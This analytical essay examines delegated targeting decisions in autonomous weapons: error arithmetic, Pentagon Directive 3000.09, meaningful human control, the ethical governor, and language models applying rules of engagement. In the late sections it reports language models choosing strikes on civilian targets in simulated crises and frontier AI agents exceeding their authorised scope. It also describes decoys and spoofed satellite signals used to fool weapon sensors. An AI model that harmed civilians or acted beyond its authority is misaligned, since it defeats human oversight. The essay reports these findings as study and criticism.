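On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine naval pilots fired Exocet missiles at British ships they had found on radar. An Exocet flies to where its target should be, switches on its own radar and homes in on what it finds there. The British had fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that mislead radar. The missiles ended up hitting the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores for the landing force, and twelve men died.

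This case does little to weaken the delegation thesis, even though the missiles probably did not hit the ship the pilots had aimed at. The pilots had looked at that patch of sea minutes earlier and had good reason to think the ships in it belonged to the British force. A supply ship for the landings was also a lawful target that they would have been glad to hit.

The six-hour patrol is harder. At 40 km an hour a vehicle can cross the 20-kilometre box in half an hour, so the traffic inside could change completely a dozen times before the permission lapses. What the commander saw on a drone's video feed at six is out of date by half past ten. He has to rely on facts that change slowly: hardly anyone but an army owns a missile launcher, the enemy's missile force has been declared hostile, and his own side has kept its launchers out of the box. Those facts are probably enough to authorise an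 attack on a launcher in open country, but they do not show whether the launcher has stopped near civilians, such as a queue outside a bakery.

The same problem affects the card's rule that the commander may approve only attacks in which he expects no civilian death. Suppose that, based on past weeks, one launcher in ten stops near houses. He then expects no deaths from a typical attack but sees a real chance of a death at some point in the patrol. His only decision is whether to launch the patrol, so he should apply the rule to the patrol as a whole, which probably means asking the next commander up. If he applies it to each attack separately, he keeps a decision that the card was meant to reserve for someone more senior.

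The law leaves some room for this kind of counting, because the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not say where one attack ends and the next begins. It does forbid a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one, a rule prompted by the area bombing of the Second World War. A commander who makes one judgement for a search box covering a dozen villages is making a similar mistake, even though the search box is not a bombardment.

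Now suppose the munitions return to recharge and go out again, attacking any military vehicle in a whole province until somebody orders them to stop. Over the following months, the enemy gives some of its lorries to a civilian fire brigade, an allied battalion arrives with captured vehicles, diplomats agree a truce in one district, and the commander who gave the order goes home. Every attack still traces back to his order, but he decided on a policy about vehicles rather than on each attack. That is close to writing rules of engagement, which a battery commander has no authority to do. Deciding when to stop fighting is part of political authority, and a deployment without an end date takes some of that power away from the government by default.

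The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 dealt with an early version of this problem. It forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them.

### How breadth dilutes a decision

An authorisation can be broad in area, duration, class of target and number of engagements. The effect of the number of engagements is the easiest to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that any one engagement falls outside what the commander authorised. If the engagements are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* engagements does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

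| Chance per engagement | 10 engagements | 100 engagements | 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A commander who approves one engagement with a 1 per cent chance of attacking something he never authorised takes a small risk, but if he approves a hundred in one order, he should expect about one such attack and can hardly call it unforeseeable afterwards. For the risk over 100 engagements to be only 1 per cent, the weapon would have to go wrong just once in 10,000 engagements. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble the war.

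In practice the errors will not be independent, because every munition carries the same software. A fault might show up only in certain weather, on one day in a hundred, and spoil every engagement that day. A commander who orders 100 engagements for one day would face only a 1 per cent chance of any bad attack, but if the fault did show up that day, all 100 attacks would go wrong. The long-run average would be the same as before.

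Area and time matter because *p* depends on what else is in the box as well as on the weapon. If 2,000 lorries drive through during the patrol and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, it will attack about two lorries. If it also attacks the three real launchers, two of its five attacks are wrong, although it judged 99.9 per cent of the lorries correctly. If the patrol lasts twice as long, the software will attack about four lorries, but there may be no more launchers to find. Once the launchers have gone, every further attack is a mistake. Widening the target class from "launchers" to "military vehicles" also gives the software many more civilian lookalikes to mistake for targets.

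Shorter permissions help with some of this. If the commander has to renew a six-hour patrol every hour, he decides six times instead of once, each time with newer information. He can stop the patrol after it attacks the first lorry by mistake, provided someone tells him, but the software is no better at telling lorries from launchers.

### Directive 3000.09

The American military has tried harder than most to put such limits into policy. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and his annotated text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), explains the January 2023 edition. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a design requirement.

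A weapon can meet the standard if it allows its crew to exercise judgement, even if they don't do so. The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" in the directive. In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that people can exercise judgement over the use of force without controlling the weapon manually.

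The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or carries out its use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable ROE. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a deployment without an end date is consistent with the commander's intent if he meant it to be open-ended.

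Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before troops receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check how the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to "non-targets". In the second, they need evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that does not work as intended, and that a monitoring system will detect changes in its surroundings or data.

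Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones by engaging equipment rather than people;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The munitions on the invented card fit none of these, so they would need both approvals. If the officials had approved them for desert use, searching suburbs with them could require a new review because the surroundings would be so different. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

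Lawfare points out that people inside and outside the Pentagon have often mistaken the directive for a ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. Worry about this change proved groundless because the new edition defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch also noted.

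The directive's account of failure is its most useful part for the delegation thesis. When the original version came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive's guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2023 glossary defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, ROE and commander's intent.

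By that standard a weapon can follow its settings exactly and still go wrong. It might destroy a launcher that allied troops captured an hour earlier. The launcher fits the weapon's settings for target description, area and time, but no commander wanted it destroyed. Under the Pentagon's definition this is an unintended engagement, whereas under the simple form of the delegation thesis it would be the commander's decision.

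The weak point is that a commander's intentions can be very broad. The more he is willing to have destroyed, the fewer engagements count as unintended, although the law and the ROE still limit what he may order. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so readers cannot tell whether 63 per cent over a hundred engagements would qualify.

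Approvals also depend on people with the time and knowledge to check. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

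### The targeting doctrine of April 2026 and the missing update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know its wording mainly from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

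Moving a person from initiating attacks to monitoring them changes how attacks are authorised. When the system starts an attack and she can only stop it, her silence counts as approval, so the attack goes ahead even if she is busy, asleep or unsure. If she had to start each attack herself, nothing would happen in those cases.

The chapter is about the future and does not authorise anyone to use such a system now. Bloomberg also quotes passages that warn against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and hold commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that statement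 covers all the department's weapons, it is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Defense Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly covers buying, securing and governing AI for national security. No new edition seems to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so it may still have met the deadline.

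Human Rights Watch has claimed that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 dropped the human-judgment standard. A memo from that month, quoted by KJZZ, promises an "AI-first" fighting force. But omitting the standard from a memo does not repeal the directive that contains it. In June the President ordered the directive updated, not cancelled, and Bloomberg still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as current policy. The claim therefore goes too far if it means that the Pentagon had abolished the standard, though it may be a fair warning about where policy is heading.

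The presidential memorandum supports that warning a little, since it never uses the phrase "human judgment". The updated directive is to promote AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". This definition excludes machines, which is consistent with the principle that authority stays with people. But the six-hour patrol could respect the chain of command in this sense even if no individual judged any particular attack.

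A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that adversaries could trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops on an ally's territory, so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases (Gallego, 2026). If he is right, an enemy can try to cause an out-of-scope attack, and the 1 per cent in the table could rise once the enemy works out how the weapon recognises its targets.

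### Does the law require a person to judge each attack?

The First Additional Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to refrain if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that these duties require an attacker to take feasible precautions, but do not require a human to make a judgement just before the weapon strikes. A weapon's own sensors may offer the best available check on a target, and if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, the duty to choose means carefully may even be a reason to use it.

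The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a similar position, but on the ground that the rules on distinguishing and weighing targets bind persons. A weapon therefore does not need to be able to make legal determinations, but the people who use it must make sure that their use is lawful.

This argument is convincing for the Exocet, and probably for a patrol over empty desert. It gets weaker as conditions change after launch. If the duties bind people, someone must be able to carry them out, and nobody can compare the harm from an attack with its advantage months ahead, before either is known. The protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, but does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If only the weapon is monitoring the target and it cannot detect the change, the attack goes ahead. So the law requires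 a human judgement informed enough to cover the attack, though it does not seem to require one at the last second.

### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Campaigners wanted a more specific standard for the attack itself. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what such control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for users; human judgement and a chance to intervene in good time; and accountability. Article 36 wanted this control over individual attacks because a commander could otherwise claim to control a whole campaign by having ordered it.

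"Meaningful" human control is as vague a standard as "appropriate" human judgement, but it always requires some control, whereas the appropriate level of judgement for a given function could be none. On most readings, the Exocet would meet the "meaningful" standard and the open-ended deployment would not. Campaigners who want a person to understand each target in its surroundings would reject the six-hour patrol, while others would allow it in a small area with no civilians and a reliable way to stop the weapon.

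*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical definition of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to watch a screen. It sets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The truce in one district illustrates tracking. It is an excellent reason not to attack there, but the munitions cannot respond to it if nobody has given them that information.

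In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof argued that the debate had the wrong focus because armed forces spread control across the whole targeting process. Analysts study a site, lawyers and commanders review it, and planners choose the weapon and the time. In a planned strike with satellite-guided bombs, the pilot may release them at coordinates without seeing the building. If control required the last person in this process to know everything about the target, ordinary air forces would often lack it already. Australia described a similar system at the Geneva talks in 2019, with layers of control running from a weapon's design through training and ROE to its use.

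Ekelhof describes existing practice well, but in her example somebody has studied the building and approved it as a target, even though the pilot has not seen it. On the battery commander's patrol, nobody has studied the launcher, and people at the earlier layers have checked only the description that the software is supposed to match.

A layered process can also let an error through because each person assumes somebody else has checked. Early reports attributed the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence, and people were involved throughout the targeting process.

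### Weapons outside the chain of command

In 2022, a group of European states including France and Germany proposed a narrower test. States would outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible human chain of command, and regulate the others. France's defence ethics committee had described such a weapon in 2021 as one that could change its own operating rules, including those on whom to engage, and make decisions without the military command assessing the situation. The committee opposed these weapons partly because they would break the chain of command.

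Campaigners reply that this prohibits only weapons that choose which war to fight, which no army wants. British policy drew a similar complaint when it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised that definition as out of step with those of most other governments. If the threshold is high enough, a government can promise never to build autonomous weapons without changing what it plans to buy.

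The campaigners are right if "completely outside" is read strictly. Commanders launched the Exocet and the patrol, and a commander started even the open-ended deployment. None of the three operates completely outside the chain of command, so the ban would not cover them.

Their claim about what "no army wants" is weaker. The American doctrine of April 2026 anticipates that the force may need completely autonomous systems, though this does not mean that anyone wants those systems to rewrite their own rules. A ban can also be worth having before demand grows. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, which armies had developed but hardly used.

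The phrase would be more useful if states took it to mean that, for as long as the weapon is active, a named person must hold current authority for it, know that it is active, and be able to end its permission to attack or rely on that permission to expire within a fixed time. The Exocet would pass because it is spent within minutes. The patrol would pass if the battery kept track of its munitions and they stopped attacking after six hours. The open-ended deployment would fail once its commander had gone home and no successor had taken over his authority. This reading would still permit plenty of bad decisions, such as a six-hour patrol over a crowded city, so it could not replace rules on civilian harm or on how much the commander must know. But it would ban leaving a weapon active when nobody holds authority for it, which an army might be tempted to do, if only out of carelessness.

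### What a commander should have to do first

The most practical proposal comes from the US Army War College. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) observes that Directive 3000.09 describes at length how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives little guidance on when, where and how a commander may use one. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to add this guidance under four headings.

*Certification* means special training for people who plan or order the use of such weapons. Under *authority*, a certified staff exercises the judgement needed to launch by completing the normal planning for a lawful attack. Deveraux warns against keeping that authority at unnecessarily high levels. *Restrictions* would include limits on the kinds of target and situation, but most would come from a checklist that planners work through for each mission. *Accountability* would require investigating unintended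 engagements and perhaps keeping a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

Deveraux suggests that an Army centre could take charge of the training and guidance. Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is unlikely to do so soon, because the Pentagon does not expect it to begin operating until October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent writes that the command needs statutory authorisation, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the President can create it under existing law, although its special budget powers may need legislation.

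Deveraux defends the scheme by claiming that a human is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. That is true, but it is just as true of a minefield laid forty years ago, and it holds whether the authorisation was careful or careless.

The checklist would make the battery commander's staff write down what they know about the box and how long they expect that information to stay true. A superior could send the plan back if the answers were inadequate. The staff planning the open-ended deployment would have no end time to enter.

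## Which rules of engagement a machine can apply

Once the munition is in the air and out of contact, its software has to apply the card alone, however carefully the battery commander's staff filled in their checklist. It can apply some lines more reliably than any soldier. Its sensors and lists limit how well it can apply others, and a few lines require judgement that nobody has managed to write as software.

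### Sorting the card

| Line on the card | What the software has to work with | How well it can apply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its own position and the corners of the box | Almost exactly |
| Time | A clock | Almost exactly |
| Protected sites | Two positions and a list of sites | Exact on distance, but no better than the list |
| Target and identification | Camera images and a model of how launchers look | Well where conditions resemble the training pictures |
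| Civilian harm | An estimate of who is nearby and a cut-off | Roughly, once a person has chosen the cut-off |
| Self-defence | Signs of a hostile act or hostile intent | Sometimes for acts, poorly for intent |

Limits on area and time are the easiest for a machine to apply. A pilot chasing a target may leave the permitted area without noticing, but software will not. Someone still has to define the limits, and a programmer who does so without asking anyone is writing a small part of the rules of engagement. A six-hour limit could run from the order or from the launch. A 500-metre exclusion zone around a hospital could be measured from its front gate or its nearest wall, which may be 300 metres apart on a large site. If the list of protected sites records only a point at the gate, a launcher 600 metres from that point would fall outside the zone even if it stood 300 metres from a ward.

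The rule that an attack expected to kill civilians must go to the next commander cannot be put into software as written. An honest estimate of the chance of a civilian death is almost never zero, so the software would refer almost every attack. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, for example by treating a chance below 2 per cent as no expected death. Estimating the chance is partly arithmetic, since staffs know the reach of the warhead and can guess how many people are in a building at a given hour. The legal test is whether the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and these have no common unit. Officers can score a launcher's importance, but they are making that judgement themselves when they choose the score.

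Hostile intent is harder for a machine to identify than a hostile act. A sensor can often record an act, such as a missile leaving its rail, but not what somebody is about to do. Programmers can list warning signs, such as a lorry speeding towards a checkpoint, but the lorry may be carrying a bomb or its brakes may have failed. Automatic air defences avoid much of this difficulty, because an incoming missile rarely has an innocent explanation.

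Commander's intent does not appear on the card, although it guides how a good subordinate applies every rule there. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes writing ROE, targeting directives and commander's intent as clauses that a legal officer reviews and a machine then executes. For some classes of engagement, several designated officers would each control a separate legal lock, and force would be possible only if every lock permitted it. This is a sensible precaution against a single hacked or faulty component, but it does less for commander's intent. Intent written as a clause becomes another order, covering only the situations its drafter thought of. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

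*Policy Cards* (2025) gives machine-readable rules for a defence planning assistant that helps coordinate an alliance's drones. The rules forbid any autonomous attack and require the software to refer target designations to a higher authority. Such rules are easier for a machine to follow well because they leave the hard decisions to people.

### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s the US Army paid for research at a Georgia Institute of Technology laboratory on armed robots that would stay within the law and their rules of engagement. Ronald Arkin, the laboratory's director, wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that the goal was robots that follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. His team's best-known design is the *ethical governor*, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits.

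The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It can pass, adjust or block a proposed attack, but cannot start one. It stores each rule as a logical condition, with the rule's origin, a plain-language description and a switch that turns the rule on or off. Rules from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. Operators load the rules of engagement for each mission into short-term memory.

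Every rule is either a prohibition or an obligation. The robot's sensors supply a class for each object, such as "combatant", and a confidence λ, and someone sets a minimum confidence τ before the mission. If F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations, the robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and none of F₁ … Fₘ is true, and at least one of O₁ … Oₙ is true.

A person must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must be militarily necessary.

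Unusually, the governor blocks any attack that no active rule requires, even one that ordinary ROE would permit. To use the governor with the invented card, the commander would have to add his order to destroy the enemy's launchers as an obligation.

Suppose he does so, and sets the minimum confidence at 95 per cent and the cut-off for civilian harm at 2 per cent. At half past ten the munition finds a shape under a camouflage net. The governor would then work as follows:

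1. The camera software classifies the shape as a launcher with 97 per cent confidence, which is above the minimum.
2. The shape is inside the box, and four and a half hours have passed since launch, so neither the area nor the time prohibition is true.
3. The nearest listed site is a clinic 500 metres to the east and 400 metres to the north. The distance is √(500² + 400²), or about 640 metres, so the prohibition on protected sites is not true either.
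4. The software estimates a 1 per cent chance of a civilian death, which is below the cut-off.
5. The obligation to destroy launchers applies, so the governor looks for the approach that would do the least harm and lets the munition attack.

If the clinic had been 400 metres east and 200 metres north, the distance would have been about 447 metres, and the governor would have blocked the attack and recorded the reason.

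The prototype ran only in simulation, on a drone whose default was to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched weapons and release points until it found a way to bomb the convoy without damaging either building, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

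A table determined whether that was acceptable. It matched five levels of military necessity with the civilian damage allowed at each, from none at the lowest level to high damage at the highest. The designers made up the values for the demonstration. In a real operation, an officer would choose the level before anyone knew about the taxi, and the governor would apply that level to the people inside.

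### When the check is right and the information is wrong

Suppose the clinic's staff moved their patients overnight to a school 300 metres from the launcher, but the list still gives the old address. The governor correctly calculates that the old address is 640 metres from the launcher, so the munition attacks, even though the patients are now well inside the distance that the card was meant to protect.

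Something similar happened in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, with people involved at every stage. An American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, which planners had taken for a Yugoslav arms agency, and three people died. American officials said afterwards that the bombs had hit the coordinates they were given, but that their databases still listed the embassy at its former address, so checking the target against them did not reveal the error. China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

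Target classification can fail in the same way. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it. That figure measures how well the image matches what the software learned, so it can be high even when no enemy truck is there. An enemy could have put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool the sensor, or fog could make every vehicle look like a truck. Raising the minimum confidence to 99 per cent would not help much if the cut-outs were convincing enough.

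Even the area rule depends on accurate position data. Jammers can broadcast false satellite signals, and a munition that relies on them may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is several kilometres outside. Engineers can add checks on the information a munition uses. For example, they could program it to compare its satellite position with its record of speed and heading, and to cancel an attack if its list of protected sites is more than a day old. The age limit would prevent attacks based on a neglected list, but it would not detect that a clinic had moved that morning.

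### Instructions written before contact is lost

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write an *advance control directive* to deal with decisions that people cannot make at the time. A commander would write one before sending out a machine that will act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or beyond radio range. The idea comes from the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

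Her indicative list of contents has nine items:

- a general description of the machine, including its sensors and weak points;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can operate;
- the missions authorised, with their parameters;
- the legal and policy framework;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- the division of responsibility between manufacturer, commander and others;
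- safety procedures;
- what to do with a damaged machine;
- the records it must keep for later review.

A rules card has room for the missions and a little of the law. The entry on goals and risk would let the battery commander record that he is attacking launchers to stop missile fire on a port, and that he would rather miss a launcher than hit a lorry. An engineer could use that preference to set the minimum confidence required for an attack. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the commander's reasons with what the munition did.

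Devitt considers the preparation more important than the writing of the directive. Commanders would rehearse with the machine in simulation, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until they could follow each decision at a human pace. Lawyers and technical experts would take part. She also borrows the medical idea of informed consent, arguing that a commander who approves a directive based on partial or misleading information has not made the decision freely enough to bear moral responsibility for it.

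Devitt concedes there is a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because illness changes quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. Limiting its functions is a good reason to keep directives narrow, but sticking to the agreement is a disadvantage if the situation has changed, because a subordinate who reconsidered would then be more useful than one who followed the plan.

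Unlike a patient's directive, whose consequences fall on the patient, a commander's directive exposes the people in the search box, who have not agreed to it. Devitt accepts that commanders may take no physical risk, but thinks they have a stake because of legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. She argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified.

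### Language models as rule-followers

The ethical governor needs a programmer to translate each rule into logic. Large language models can process rules written in ordinary English, so they would not need this translation and might also handle vaguer rules.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that applies stored rules to orders at a simulated checkpoint with four gates. A user types an order for the drones and ground robots. The software finds the three rules whose wording is closest to the order and gives them to a language model, along with reports of each robot's location. The model proposes an action, and the same model, with different instructions, checks the proposal against the rules. Of the four small models tested, Gemma-2B did best, with a 100 per cent success rate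 and a response time of about four seconds.

This system could leave out a relevant rule because it shows the model only three, whereas the governor checks every active prohibition. If someone loaded the seven lines of the invented card and ordered an attack on "the launcher in the wood", the system might omit the line on protected sites because it shares hardly any words with the order. The second check would probably miss the omission, since it relies on the same model and may have the same blind spots.

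Researchers can more easily test how well language models know the rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions to about twenty models. Language models from three families drafted the questions from a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as officers' financial disclosures. People checked the answers against these sources.

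Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on clear-cut rules such as weapons control status. Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions (1.7 per cent). The researchers count a refusal as a failure because it leaves an officer without help on a lawful question.

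One sample question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring an advantage that intelligence officers call significant. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. This states the law accurately, but the model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a commander would. The source documents are also public, so some models may have been trained on them. Johns and colleagues warn that the test leaves out uncertain sensors, deception, long-term planning and broken communications, and that high scores do not make a model ready for autonomous use.

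A model can break a rule it has learned. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises run with three models. In each crisis, six copies of one model played fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions on the menu were strikes: five on military targets, five on *dual-use* targets such as bridges, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

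| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.4 |

A strike on a dual-use target such as a bridge can be lawful, so the figures for those targets are not a count of breaches. Strikes on the civilian targets conflict with the duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. They made up a small part of each model's choices, because a run allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3, or 252, actions. But they came in clusters, so a low average can hide a few runs that go badly wrong. Runs with any civilian strike had about five on average, for every model. If the strikes had fallen at random across the runs, Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90 per run would have put at least one in nearly 60 per cent of its runs, but only 16.7 per cent had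 any.

The harm per strike also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average casualty figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It answered about 95 per cent of the ARMOR questions correctly but struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulated crises. The two figures measure different things, and the studies may have used different versions of the model, but the results are a good reason not to treat an exam score as evidence of how a model will behave.

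Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation had no human comparison group, and that it may have encouraged aggression because about half of the options on its menu were strikes. The models played governments, which is a very different task from guiding a munition. They also didn't have to identify targets, because the menu labelled the hospital as a hospital. A governor with a simple ban on civilian targets would therefore have stopped every one of those strikes without needing to understand the crisis. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

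Testing a newer model would not settle how it behaves in service. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They focused on *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and a memory of earlier work. Because its memory grows, such a system may differ from the one that passed a test a week earlier, even if nobody has changed it. The researchers conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Better methods might support narrower claims, such as that the system stays within a bounded mission or that separate software enforces certain limits while it runs. The researchers also want test evidence to have an expiry date. In civilian tests during 2026, several frontier AI agents exceeded the scope their developers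 had authorised.

### Machines against frightened soldiers

Human soldiers do not always follow their rules of engagement. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. Roughly one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or needlessly damaging their property, and just under one in ten said their unit modified the rules to accomplish the mission. Those who were angry or had lost a comrade were more likely to behave badly.

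Arkin thinks robots could do better than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching figure may shoot to save his own life, while a commander can risk losing a robot that waits. Robots also feel no anger or fear, can combine more information in less time, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts earlier assumptions. Arkin does not claim that they would be perfect. He lists several unsolved problems, including turning the laws of war into a form that software can use and telling combatants from non-combatants.

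The survey is good evidence for his argument, but weaker than he hopes where units modified their ROE, because an angry unit might loosen a robot's rules even though the robot would not do so out of anger. In the ethical governor, two people had to approve changes to the law-of-war rules, but operators could override mission ROE with a switch.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the kind of mistake that Arkin hoped machines would prevent. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

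Ramos grants that AI software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause mistakes. In close combat on the ground, he argues, software compares patterns and cannot judge what people mean to do, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

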